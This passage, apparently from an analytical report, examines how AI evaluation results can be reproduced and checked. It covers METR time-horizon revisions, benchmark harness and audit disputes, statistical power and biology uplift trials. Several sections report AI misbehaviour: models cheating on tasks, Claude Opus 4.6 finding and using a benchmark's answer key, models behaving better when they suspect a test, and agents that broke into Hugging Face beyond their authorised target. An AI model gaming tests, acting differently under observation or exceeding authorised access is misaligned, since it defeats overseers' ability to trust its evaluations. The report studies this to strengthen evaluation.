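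METR gives the 80% horizon as *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*), which is correct if the curve uses natural logarithms. If *h* = 320 and *β* = 0.6 was fitted with base-2 logarithms, that formula gives 32 minutes instead of 65. Both versions of the method give the same horizon when fitted to data, because the fitted *β* adjusts to the choice of logarithm (0.6 in base 2 is equivalent to 0.87 with natural logarithms). But a reader who took the slope from one document and the formula from another would be wrong by a factor of two, and the result would not look odd.

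METR computes its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It samples with replacement, first task families from its own set, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore shows roughly how much the horizon might change if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times.

### Three revisions in 2026

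In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the revisions and removals fixed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy for a model to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR also replaced its own test software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

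METR estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models with old ones. It left out models that developers had withdrawn, models too old for the new software, and models that were well behind the leaders when they came out. These are the seven models with both old and new figures in its comparison, with horizons in minutes:

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
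| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change compared with its old interval of about 2 to 21 hours. More importantly, estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose, so the new version shows faster progress even though none of the models had changed.

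The simpler March correction removed a penalty on steep curves from METR's fitting code. The code had maximised 10*L* − *β*², where *L* is the sum above, instead of *L* itself. This made every curve slightly too shallow. A very capable model passes most of the tasks in the set, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR published both formulas, so a reader can reproduce the mistaken figures as well as the corrected ones. The 320-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

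By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and a METR progress report (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next revision, with a new account of task difficulty and a capability model abbreviated MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

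Some of the new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

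Both news reports describe METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months. Four months is closer to the Time Horizon 1.1 result for models since 2023, so the reporters seem to have attributed a later version's result to the first. Doubling every 3.6 months is slightly faster than doubling every four and nearly twice as fast as doubling every seven, but it is slower than METR's shortest-window estimate from January, which was 89 days, or just under three months.

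These comparisons are fair only if enough older models have scores on the November tasks. Without those scores, a week-long horizon for GPT-6 Astra and a five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 are results from different sets of tasks and can't be compared directly.

### How far reasonable choices move the result

The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the trend. METR published estimates for three windows under both versions:

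| Models in the trend | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year under 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The last column converts each doubling time *D* into yearly growth, 2^(365/*D*). METR's data can be accurately reported as showing horizons growing either 3.6 or 17 times a year. The shorter window is more relevant if progress really did speed up in 2024, but it contains fewer models. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that when METR first raised the possibility in 2025, it had only six data points for the faster rate.

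The top row looks more stable than it is because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, which leaves both trends with the same earliest points. METR described the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as progress being "20% more rapid", but a doubling time about 20% shorter means 26% more doublings per year.

Horizon estimates for single models are even more sensitive to the choice of method. METR re-estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest at the time, using several methods that a careful analyst might have chosen from the start.

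| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Give all models the same slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only the private tasks and correct the human times | 5 h 20 min |

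In the second row, oddly, giving a model extra successes lowers its score. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person a minute or two. The S-curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so the failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point further out. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon drops by a quarter while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

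The private-task result could suggest that Anthropic had trained the model on METR's public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the relevant tasks. Most of the difference comes from a few public problems about optimising machine-learning code, which Claude Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the result mainly shows that a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon by hours.

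The correction for human times is the least certain row in the table. METR estimated how much its human times vary, added more random error of the same kind, found that the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to no error. It couldn't rule out either no effect on leading models or a 60% reduction in their horizons. Still, every alternative in the table lowers the horizon, and METR found that most of the reasonable changes it tried also do so for recent models. The published interval covers all the alternatives in the table, but mainly because it is so wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and reported the interval as 5 to 66 hours.

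The rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated makes the largest difference. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three such rules and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. An evaluator can count these runs as failures, exclude them or count them as successes, and the estimate will normally rise in that order.

Cheating runs raise the same problem as the eight crashed runs, but the choice of how to count them matters more here. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the question is what the model reliably delivers, although it may hide an ability to do the work honestly. Dropping the runs favours the model if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because those tasks are then left out of the calculation. Counting the runs as successes treats finding a loophole as doing the job. The set also had no task longer than 30 hours,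 so the two larger figures are extrapolations beyond METR's data. I would not quote any of the three figures without stating how it counts cheating runs.

### What outsiders found

Two outside analysts have recently reworked METR's data, and both accept that models are improving quickly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the 228 tasks and 26 models to test the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. He estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, and each task's difficulty from how the models did on it. His version predicted held-out results better than METR's.

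The relationship between task length and difficulty for models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon is near the bottom of the flat range, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's is just above the top. Some of the growth between them may therefore reflect how METR's scale works, and a forecaster who extends the trend shouldn't assume that later doublings will come as easily.

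*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examines the human completion times behind METR's estimates. METR treats these times as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone would indicate. Most of METR's adjustments go in the opposite direction. The pseudonymous author published the code and disclosed that AI wrote nearly all of it.

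Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. There is a simple reason why they are more robust than the horizons. If two models released *T* days apart have horizons *h*₁ and *h*₂, the doubling time is

*D* = *T* ln 2 / ln(*h*₂/*h*₁)

If all the human times are too short by the same factor, both horizons are too short by that factor, and it cancels out of their ratio. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel. If METR found especially strong people for its hardest tasks, for example, long tasks would look shorter than they are, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the real trend would be faster than the published one. The public code and results were enough to check one worry about human times but not this one, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more data.

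Recomputing also can't show whether the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its peers. METR's paper concedes much of the first point, noting that its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* made a related argument in November 2026 with data from inside AI companies. He calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results from models' general capability scores gives estimates 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam accepts that METR's times reflect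 generally skilled programmers and that a specialist might work up to ten times faster, but the estimates would still be three or four times longer than his figures after correcting for this.

OpenAI has published enough for a rough check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives these horizons:

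| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% figure matches Naam's, partly by luck, since his includes the adjustment and this one doesn't. It supports his claim that real work gives much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. His other claim, that progress on real work is much slower than forecast, depends on the 80% horizon, which barely changes in this calculation. But the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which isn't far from METR's trend. The 80% figures are also less reliable here, because they are well below the shortest tasks in the two groups.

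METR had already answered part of this criticism in its January note, where it explained that a model's 50% time horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than that. METR (2026) also complained there that many readers overstate the precision of its measurements. Naam is really criticizing the inference from benchmark results to workplace performance, and his evidence on that point is hard to dismiss.

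His comparison also has a weakness, because the companies' figures depend on the tasks researchers chose to give the agents. OpenAI warned that staff may have assigned different tasks as the models improved, as the Russian technology site iXBT noted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers hand over harder work once they trust the agents more, success rates can stay flat while the models get better. OpenAI also updated its method between its September and November reports, so its series needs the same scrutiny as METR's.

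### When a new figure continues an old series

METR's revisions suggest a test for continuity between versions of a method. The old and new figures should have the same definition, and some models should have scores under both versions. The producer should publish a log of what changed and estimate how much error the link between the versions adds.

Time Horizon 1.1 does well on two of these and partly meets the others. METR rescored 14 models and counted the changed tasks by type of change. It kept the same formula but acknowledges that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. Of the 228 tasks, 73 are new and 53 were revised, so only 102 are unchanged.

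The link's error is harder to pin down. METR's main reassurance is that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. That is a weak test, because those intervals allow for an entirely different set of tasks, while the two versions share many of theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 could have come out at two hours or at twenty and still passed. A better approach is to change one thing at a time, and METR did this for three models by running the old and new tasks on both sets of software. For o3, the horizons in minutes were:

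| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raise the horizon by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowers it by 17% on the old tasks and raises it by 3% on the new ones. Much of this difference is probably chance variation between runs, though METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on Vivaria when it compared them task by task on the old set. Whatever the cause, anyone converting an old horizon into a new one should allow for an error of tens of percent.

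No single conversion factor would work, because the figures fell sharply for GPT-4 but rose for recent models. These changes offset each other, so the average change across the seven models with old and new figures is only −4% on a log scale. Reporting only that average would suggest that the two versions agree, when they differ on how fast AI is improving. The error estimate has to show whether the gap between them changes with capability.

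The March correction passes much more easily. The runs and tasks were the same, every model has a figure under both formulas, and readers can see exactly which term METR removed. They can compute the difference for each model, so they don't need to estimate the link's error.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

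The 5% and 98% scores come from different sets of problems, so they aren't directly comparable. A wrong answer key can make a correct solution count as a failure, so the old score may have been too low. Even if Tier 4 had the same 42% share of faulty problems, or 21 out of 50, and the leading model of July 2025 had solved all 21 without getting credit, its true score would still have been below 50%. Most of the gain must therefore be real, but its exact size depends on how that older model scores on the corrected set.

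Even the new score doesn't quite match a recomputation, since solving 42 of 43 problems gives 97.7% after rounding, not the published 97.6%. The published figure fits if someone truncated the result instead of rounding it, or if one problem didn't count and the model solved 41 of the other 42. The difference is trivial, but publishing the counts would remove the doubt.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a different kind of continuity problem, because old scores can change without anyone testing an old model again. An index of this type estimates the capability *C* of every model and the difficulty *D* of every benchmark together. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* has the form

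σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

where *α* reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a new model does unexpectedly well on a benchmark, the estimate of that benchmark's difficulty may fall, and so may the scores of older models that did well on it. Corrections to a benchmark spread in the same way. The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten points to every *C* and every *D* leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed reference points.

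The changes can be small. OpenAI's o1 has 142.3 points in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. At Epoch's estimated pace of 14 points a year, 0.4 points is about ten days of progress. But a reader who compares one model's score from the old table with another's from the new one includes that difference in the gap between them, which could reverse the order of two models with close scores. Keeping dated copies of the full table would prevent this, and publishing the input scores and code for each edition would let outsiders see why a score changed.

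Developers have begun to keep their own versions of the index, which are harder to link to Epoch's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The different start dates may explain most of the gap. On Epoch's own scores, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

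Small differences in the index also grow when people convert them into time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. The rule comes from models that METR has measured, and Naam objects that forecasters apply it well beyond them. Applying it to a developer's internal index adds more uncertainty, unless the developer publishes scores for enough of the same models to show that its points are equivalent to Epoch's.

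## Repeating evaluations and auditing the tests

Repeating an evaluation can catch faults that recomputing its figures would miss, but it requires access to the test and the model, and enough money to run the test. Outsiders often lack at least one of these. For a time, nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated any test in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card because, as Simula noted, the company had shut down both models for every user in response to an American export-control directive. Most well-documented repeats involve public benchmarks of general ability, but tests for dangerous abilities have the same problems with harnesses, small samples and faulty questions.

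### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on whether a model finishes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

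The difference lies in what information the model retained. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations, a feature called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
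| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are each the best of six reasoning-effort settings, and they come from different settings. At the same setting, the gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness ranges from 36 to 80 points. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score, and Astra's score at the lowest setting is 34 points higher than its best Standard score. Oddly, on the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

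OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because its own products do.

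ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent basis for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores with labels. That seems right. The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to a test of dangerous capabilities, because anyone trying to misuse a model would use the settings that work best. A developer that reported only the Standard score would make its model look less capable than it is when customers use it.

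Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives the 99.9% figure when it claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

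### Two testers, one benchmark

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as software, science and security, which a model completes by typing commands into a computer. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, it reported a comfortable lead over Astra on this benchmark, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, ran the tasks itself, and Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* later quoted its scores for both models. Artificial Analysis (2026) also ran Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

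| Source of the score | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported figures | 57.9% | 66.4% |
| Artificial Analysis, own index | 59.1% | No figure yet |
| Artificial Analysis, as Journal du Net quoted it | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, in Codex | 56% | No comparable figure |

The Astra scores all lie within four points of one another. The testers disagree more about Opus 5.5, which scored 6.8 points lower in Artificial Analysis's tests than in Anthropic's. That difference was enough to turn its 8.5-point lead into a tie.

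The percentages hint at how many times each task was run. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Its 59.1% is 117 successes, and 59.6% is 118, so one more or one fewer success would explain the change in Astra's score. Neither of Anthropic's figures corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 198. Five attempts per task would fit both (219 and 191 out of 330), though this is only an inference.

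The two testers' scores for Opus 5.5 differ by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. If Anthropic did make 330 attempts and every attempt was independent, the difference would have a margin of about ±8.5 points. But that calculation overstates the role of chance, because both testers used the same tasks, and tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails add little random variation. A checker could settle the matter with scores for each task, which would show whether the gap came from a few tasks or from slightly worse results throughout.

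Harnesses are the other likely cause. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) shows OpenAI's figures for three Claude models alongside those Anthropic obtained with its own choice of harness:

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 82.7% |

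Anthropic's figure is higher for all three. This need not involve dishonesty, since a company knows which tools and prompts suit its own models and has little reason to spend as long finding them for a rival's. The comparison tables in launch announcements may therefore set one well-elicited model against several that were elicited less thoroughly.

Anyone repeating the test now also has to choose a version. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same 66 tasks but updated verifiers, the scripts that decide whether an attempt succeeded. A model could score differently on 4.1 even if its attempts were identical.

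### Three successes in ten, then six

Small samples are a bigger problem in tests for dangerous abilities, where one run can take hours and cost a lot. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated computer network. One checkpoint got all the way through in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. The second success rate is double the first, but each is based on only 10 runs.

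Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Suppose the checkpoints are equally capable, and nine of the 20 runs were going to succeed anyway. The probability that exactly *k* of those nine fall in the first group of ten is

*P*(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For *k* = 3, this is 120 × 210 / 167,960, or 15.0%. More lopsided splits in the same direction (*k* = 2, 1 or 0) add another 3.5%. An equally large gap could also have favoured the first checkpoint, so the total doubles to about 37%.

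If the checkpoints were identical, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes in 10 runs would turn up in more than a third of such comparisons. The exact 95% intervals for the success rates are 7–65% for the first checkpoint and 26–88% for the second. The second checkpoint would have needed 9 successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, because 8 gives *p* = 0.07. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

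Concluding that the checkpoints are equally capable would be just as wrong. The 37% is the probability of seeing such a gap if there is no real difference, not the probability that there is no difference. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely (a uniform prior on each) gives about a 90% chance that the second checkpoint is better. Someone deciding whether to add safeguards should take that seriously, but announcing that capability has doubled would require more runs. Recording how far each run got would also help, since a run that fails at the last step suggests more capability than one that fails at the start.

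### When the questions are wrong

Repeating a test with a faulty answer key reproduces the faults, so somebody also has to check the test itself. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and concluded that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

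OpenAI picked the 138 problems from those that models often failed, where such flaws are most likely, so the 59.4% rate doesn't describe the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This kind of audit can find flaws that lower scores but will miss those that raise them. Some of the other 362 problems could have tests that accept a wrong solution, and looking only at failures wouldn't reveal them.

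SWE-bench Verified had already been audited once, when OpenAI created it in 2024. Software developers screened problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 that they considered sound. A later review found flaws in at least 82 of those. The later reviewers had an advantage, because a strong model's failed attempts show where a test is too strict, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat "human-verified" as final.

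OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. If that share holds across the whole benchmark, SWE-bench Pro's proportion of known flaws is nearly twice that of the set it was supposed to replace. Other difficult benchmarks have also needed repairs. According to Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed environments and instructions in the previous version. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath affected a larger share of problems than OpenAI found broken in SWE-bench Pro.

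OpenAI ran both SWE-bench audits, and its own models compete on these benchmarks. No outside group seems to have re-reviewed either audit. A company has more reason to look for faults in tests where its models do badly, even if each fault it finds is real. An outside group could check for this bias by reviewing a random mix of problems that models pass and fail, without knowing which are which, and comparing its verdicts with OpenAI's.

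Faulty questions matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the failures. Suppose a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which means 100 failures, and these include all 82 flawed problems. Only 18 of the failures then reflect the model's ability. Such flaws make a good model look slightly worse on a coding benchmark, but they make it look safer on a dangerous-capability test. If correct answers to a sixth of the questions are marked wrong and the developer's threshold is 85%, a model that can answer every question correctly may never cross it.

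### A biology trial and a company's own

An uplift trial measures practical help, which multiple-choice questions can't, by comparing people given access to a model with people who aren't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks represented the steps of a workflow for producing a virus.

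The main outcome was whether a participant completed the workflow. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −8.8 to +6.1. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from about 0.2 to 2.8.

The trial didn't find that AI helped, but it couldn't rule out that AI nearly triples a novice's chances of success. Too few people finished to learn much from the main outcome. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used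 models from mid-2025, so its result can't support a claim that today's models are safe.

Developers' own trials tend to measure something easier. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 8 to 10 in each group |
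| What they did | Laboratory work | A written plan |
| Main outcome | Completing the workflow | Graders' score for the plan |
| With AI | 5.2% | 63% ± 13 |
| Internet only | 6.6% | 25% ± 13 |
| Ratio | 0.79 | 2.5 |

Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, so 2.5 was just below its limit. The width of the interval around 2.5 depends partly on what "±13" means. If it is a 95% margin, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. If it is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, the interval is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial alone couldn't show that the model's uplift was below the limit. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were necessary.

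The two trials don't contradict each other. A model can greatly improve someone's written plan and still not help them much with the practical work, where a novice's lack of manual skill may be the main obstacle. But only the trial by Hong and colleagues gives outsiders a good basis for a repeat, because they committed to an outcome beforehand and reported how many people succeeded. Repeating Anthropic's trial would require the marking scheme and graders who apply it in the same way, and much of that material is sensitive.

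### When the model recognises the test

A result can survive every repeat and still be misleading about ordinary use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, examine what happens to a safety claim if a model behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test. They define the differential as

ED = *P*_test − *P*_use

where *P* is how often the model shows some behaviour, first in test-like conditions and then in conditions that resemble everyday use.

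In the worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, ED is −0.20 and the estimated rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. The claim then fails, even though the test result seemed to support it. A gap of only five points would use up the whole safety margin.

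They also prove that a single average score can't determine the differential, because the average of two numbers doesn't determine the difference between them. Suppose one model always shows the behaviour in tests and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of the two conditions, both score 50%. An ordinary benchmark is even less informative about the differential because it samples only the test condition. More runs would narrow the interval around *P*_test but provide no information about *P*_use.

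A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and how much this matters depends on the claim. A claim that the model can do something still holds, because one genuine success proves it. A claim that the model does something 5% of the time is less reliable outside the test. Claims that a harmful behaviour stays below some limit are the most vulnerable if the model could suppress the behaviour when it suspects a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat a claim as undetermined if nobody can construct a realistic non-test version of the task.

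The evidence that models recognise tests comes mostly from the developers. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and then found and used the answer key. With an interpretability tool, Anthropic also found signs of recognition inside a model on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. None of this proves that the model behaved differently as a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same point and ask for a behavioural comparison before anyone draws a conclusion.

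OpenAI and Apollo Research came closer to such a comparison when they trained models not to scheme. Measured covert behaviour fell, but the models also reasoned more about whether they were in a test. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and fell when they introduced it, so at least part of the improvement depended on the models thinking they were being tested. The experiment can't establish the rate of covert behaviour in ordinary use, because all the measurements came from tests, including those where the reasoning was suppressed.

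Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's best single-agent BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better detector found three more unintended solutions, according to a changelog in the model's system card. Such corrections address leaked answers, but they do not show whether a model's behaviour in a test carries over to real use.

After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. The announcement does not include the number of runs behind the 0%. With 50 runs, a true rate of nearly 6% would still be compatible with seeing no cases. And if Astra can detect that an impossible task is probably a test, an outside tester could repeat the evaluation, get 0% again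 and still not know how Astra behaves when a customer gives it an impossible task.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor states a safety claim in measurable form, then prepares two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like normal work. Independent raters check whether they can tell the two apart. The auditor runs both versions on the same model, removes suspected signs of a test one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour, and publishes the original claim next to the narrower one that the evidence supports. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to published reports, so nobody knows yet how well it works in practice.

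Testing for rare behaviours would be expensive, because showing with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks takes about 30,000 realistic runs with no misbehaviour. Developers could also train a model to ignore the known signs of a test while it still responds to others. The hardest part may be agreeing on what ordinary use looks like. The developer knows most about how customers use its model, but if it alone chooses the comparison tasks, it can choose ones on which the model behaves well. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to help choose the tasks and outsiders to be able to contest the choice.

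## METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research

In its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic argued that its models weren't yet automating or accelerating AI research enough to be a serious danger. This is one of its most consequential safety evaluation claims, and it depends on a measurement of how fast the company does its own research. An outsider with enough access can repeat a benchmark, but not that measurement. METR reviewed the argument in May and again in November, and Anthropic changed its evidence between the two reviews.

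The danger is a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how it might work. If a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to AI, the next, more powerful model arrives sooner and takes over still more of the work. Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Anthropic's threshold is meant to give early warning of this. By the time its models reach the threshold, the company plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

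### What "twice as fast" means

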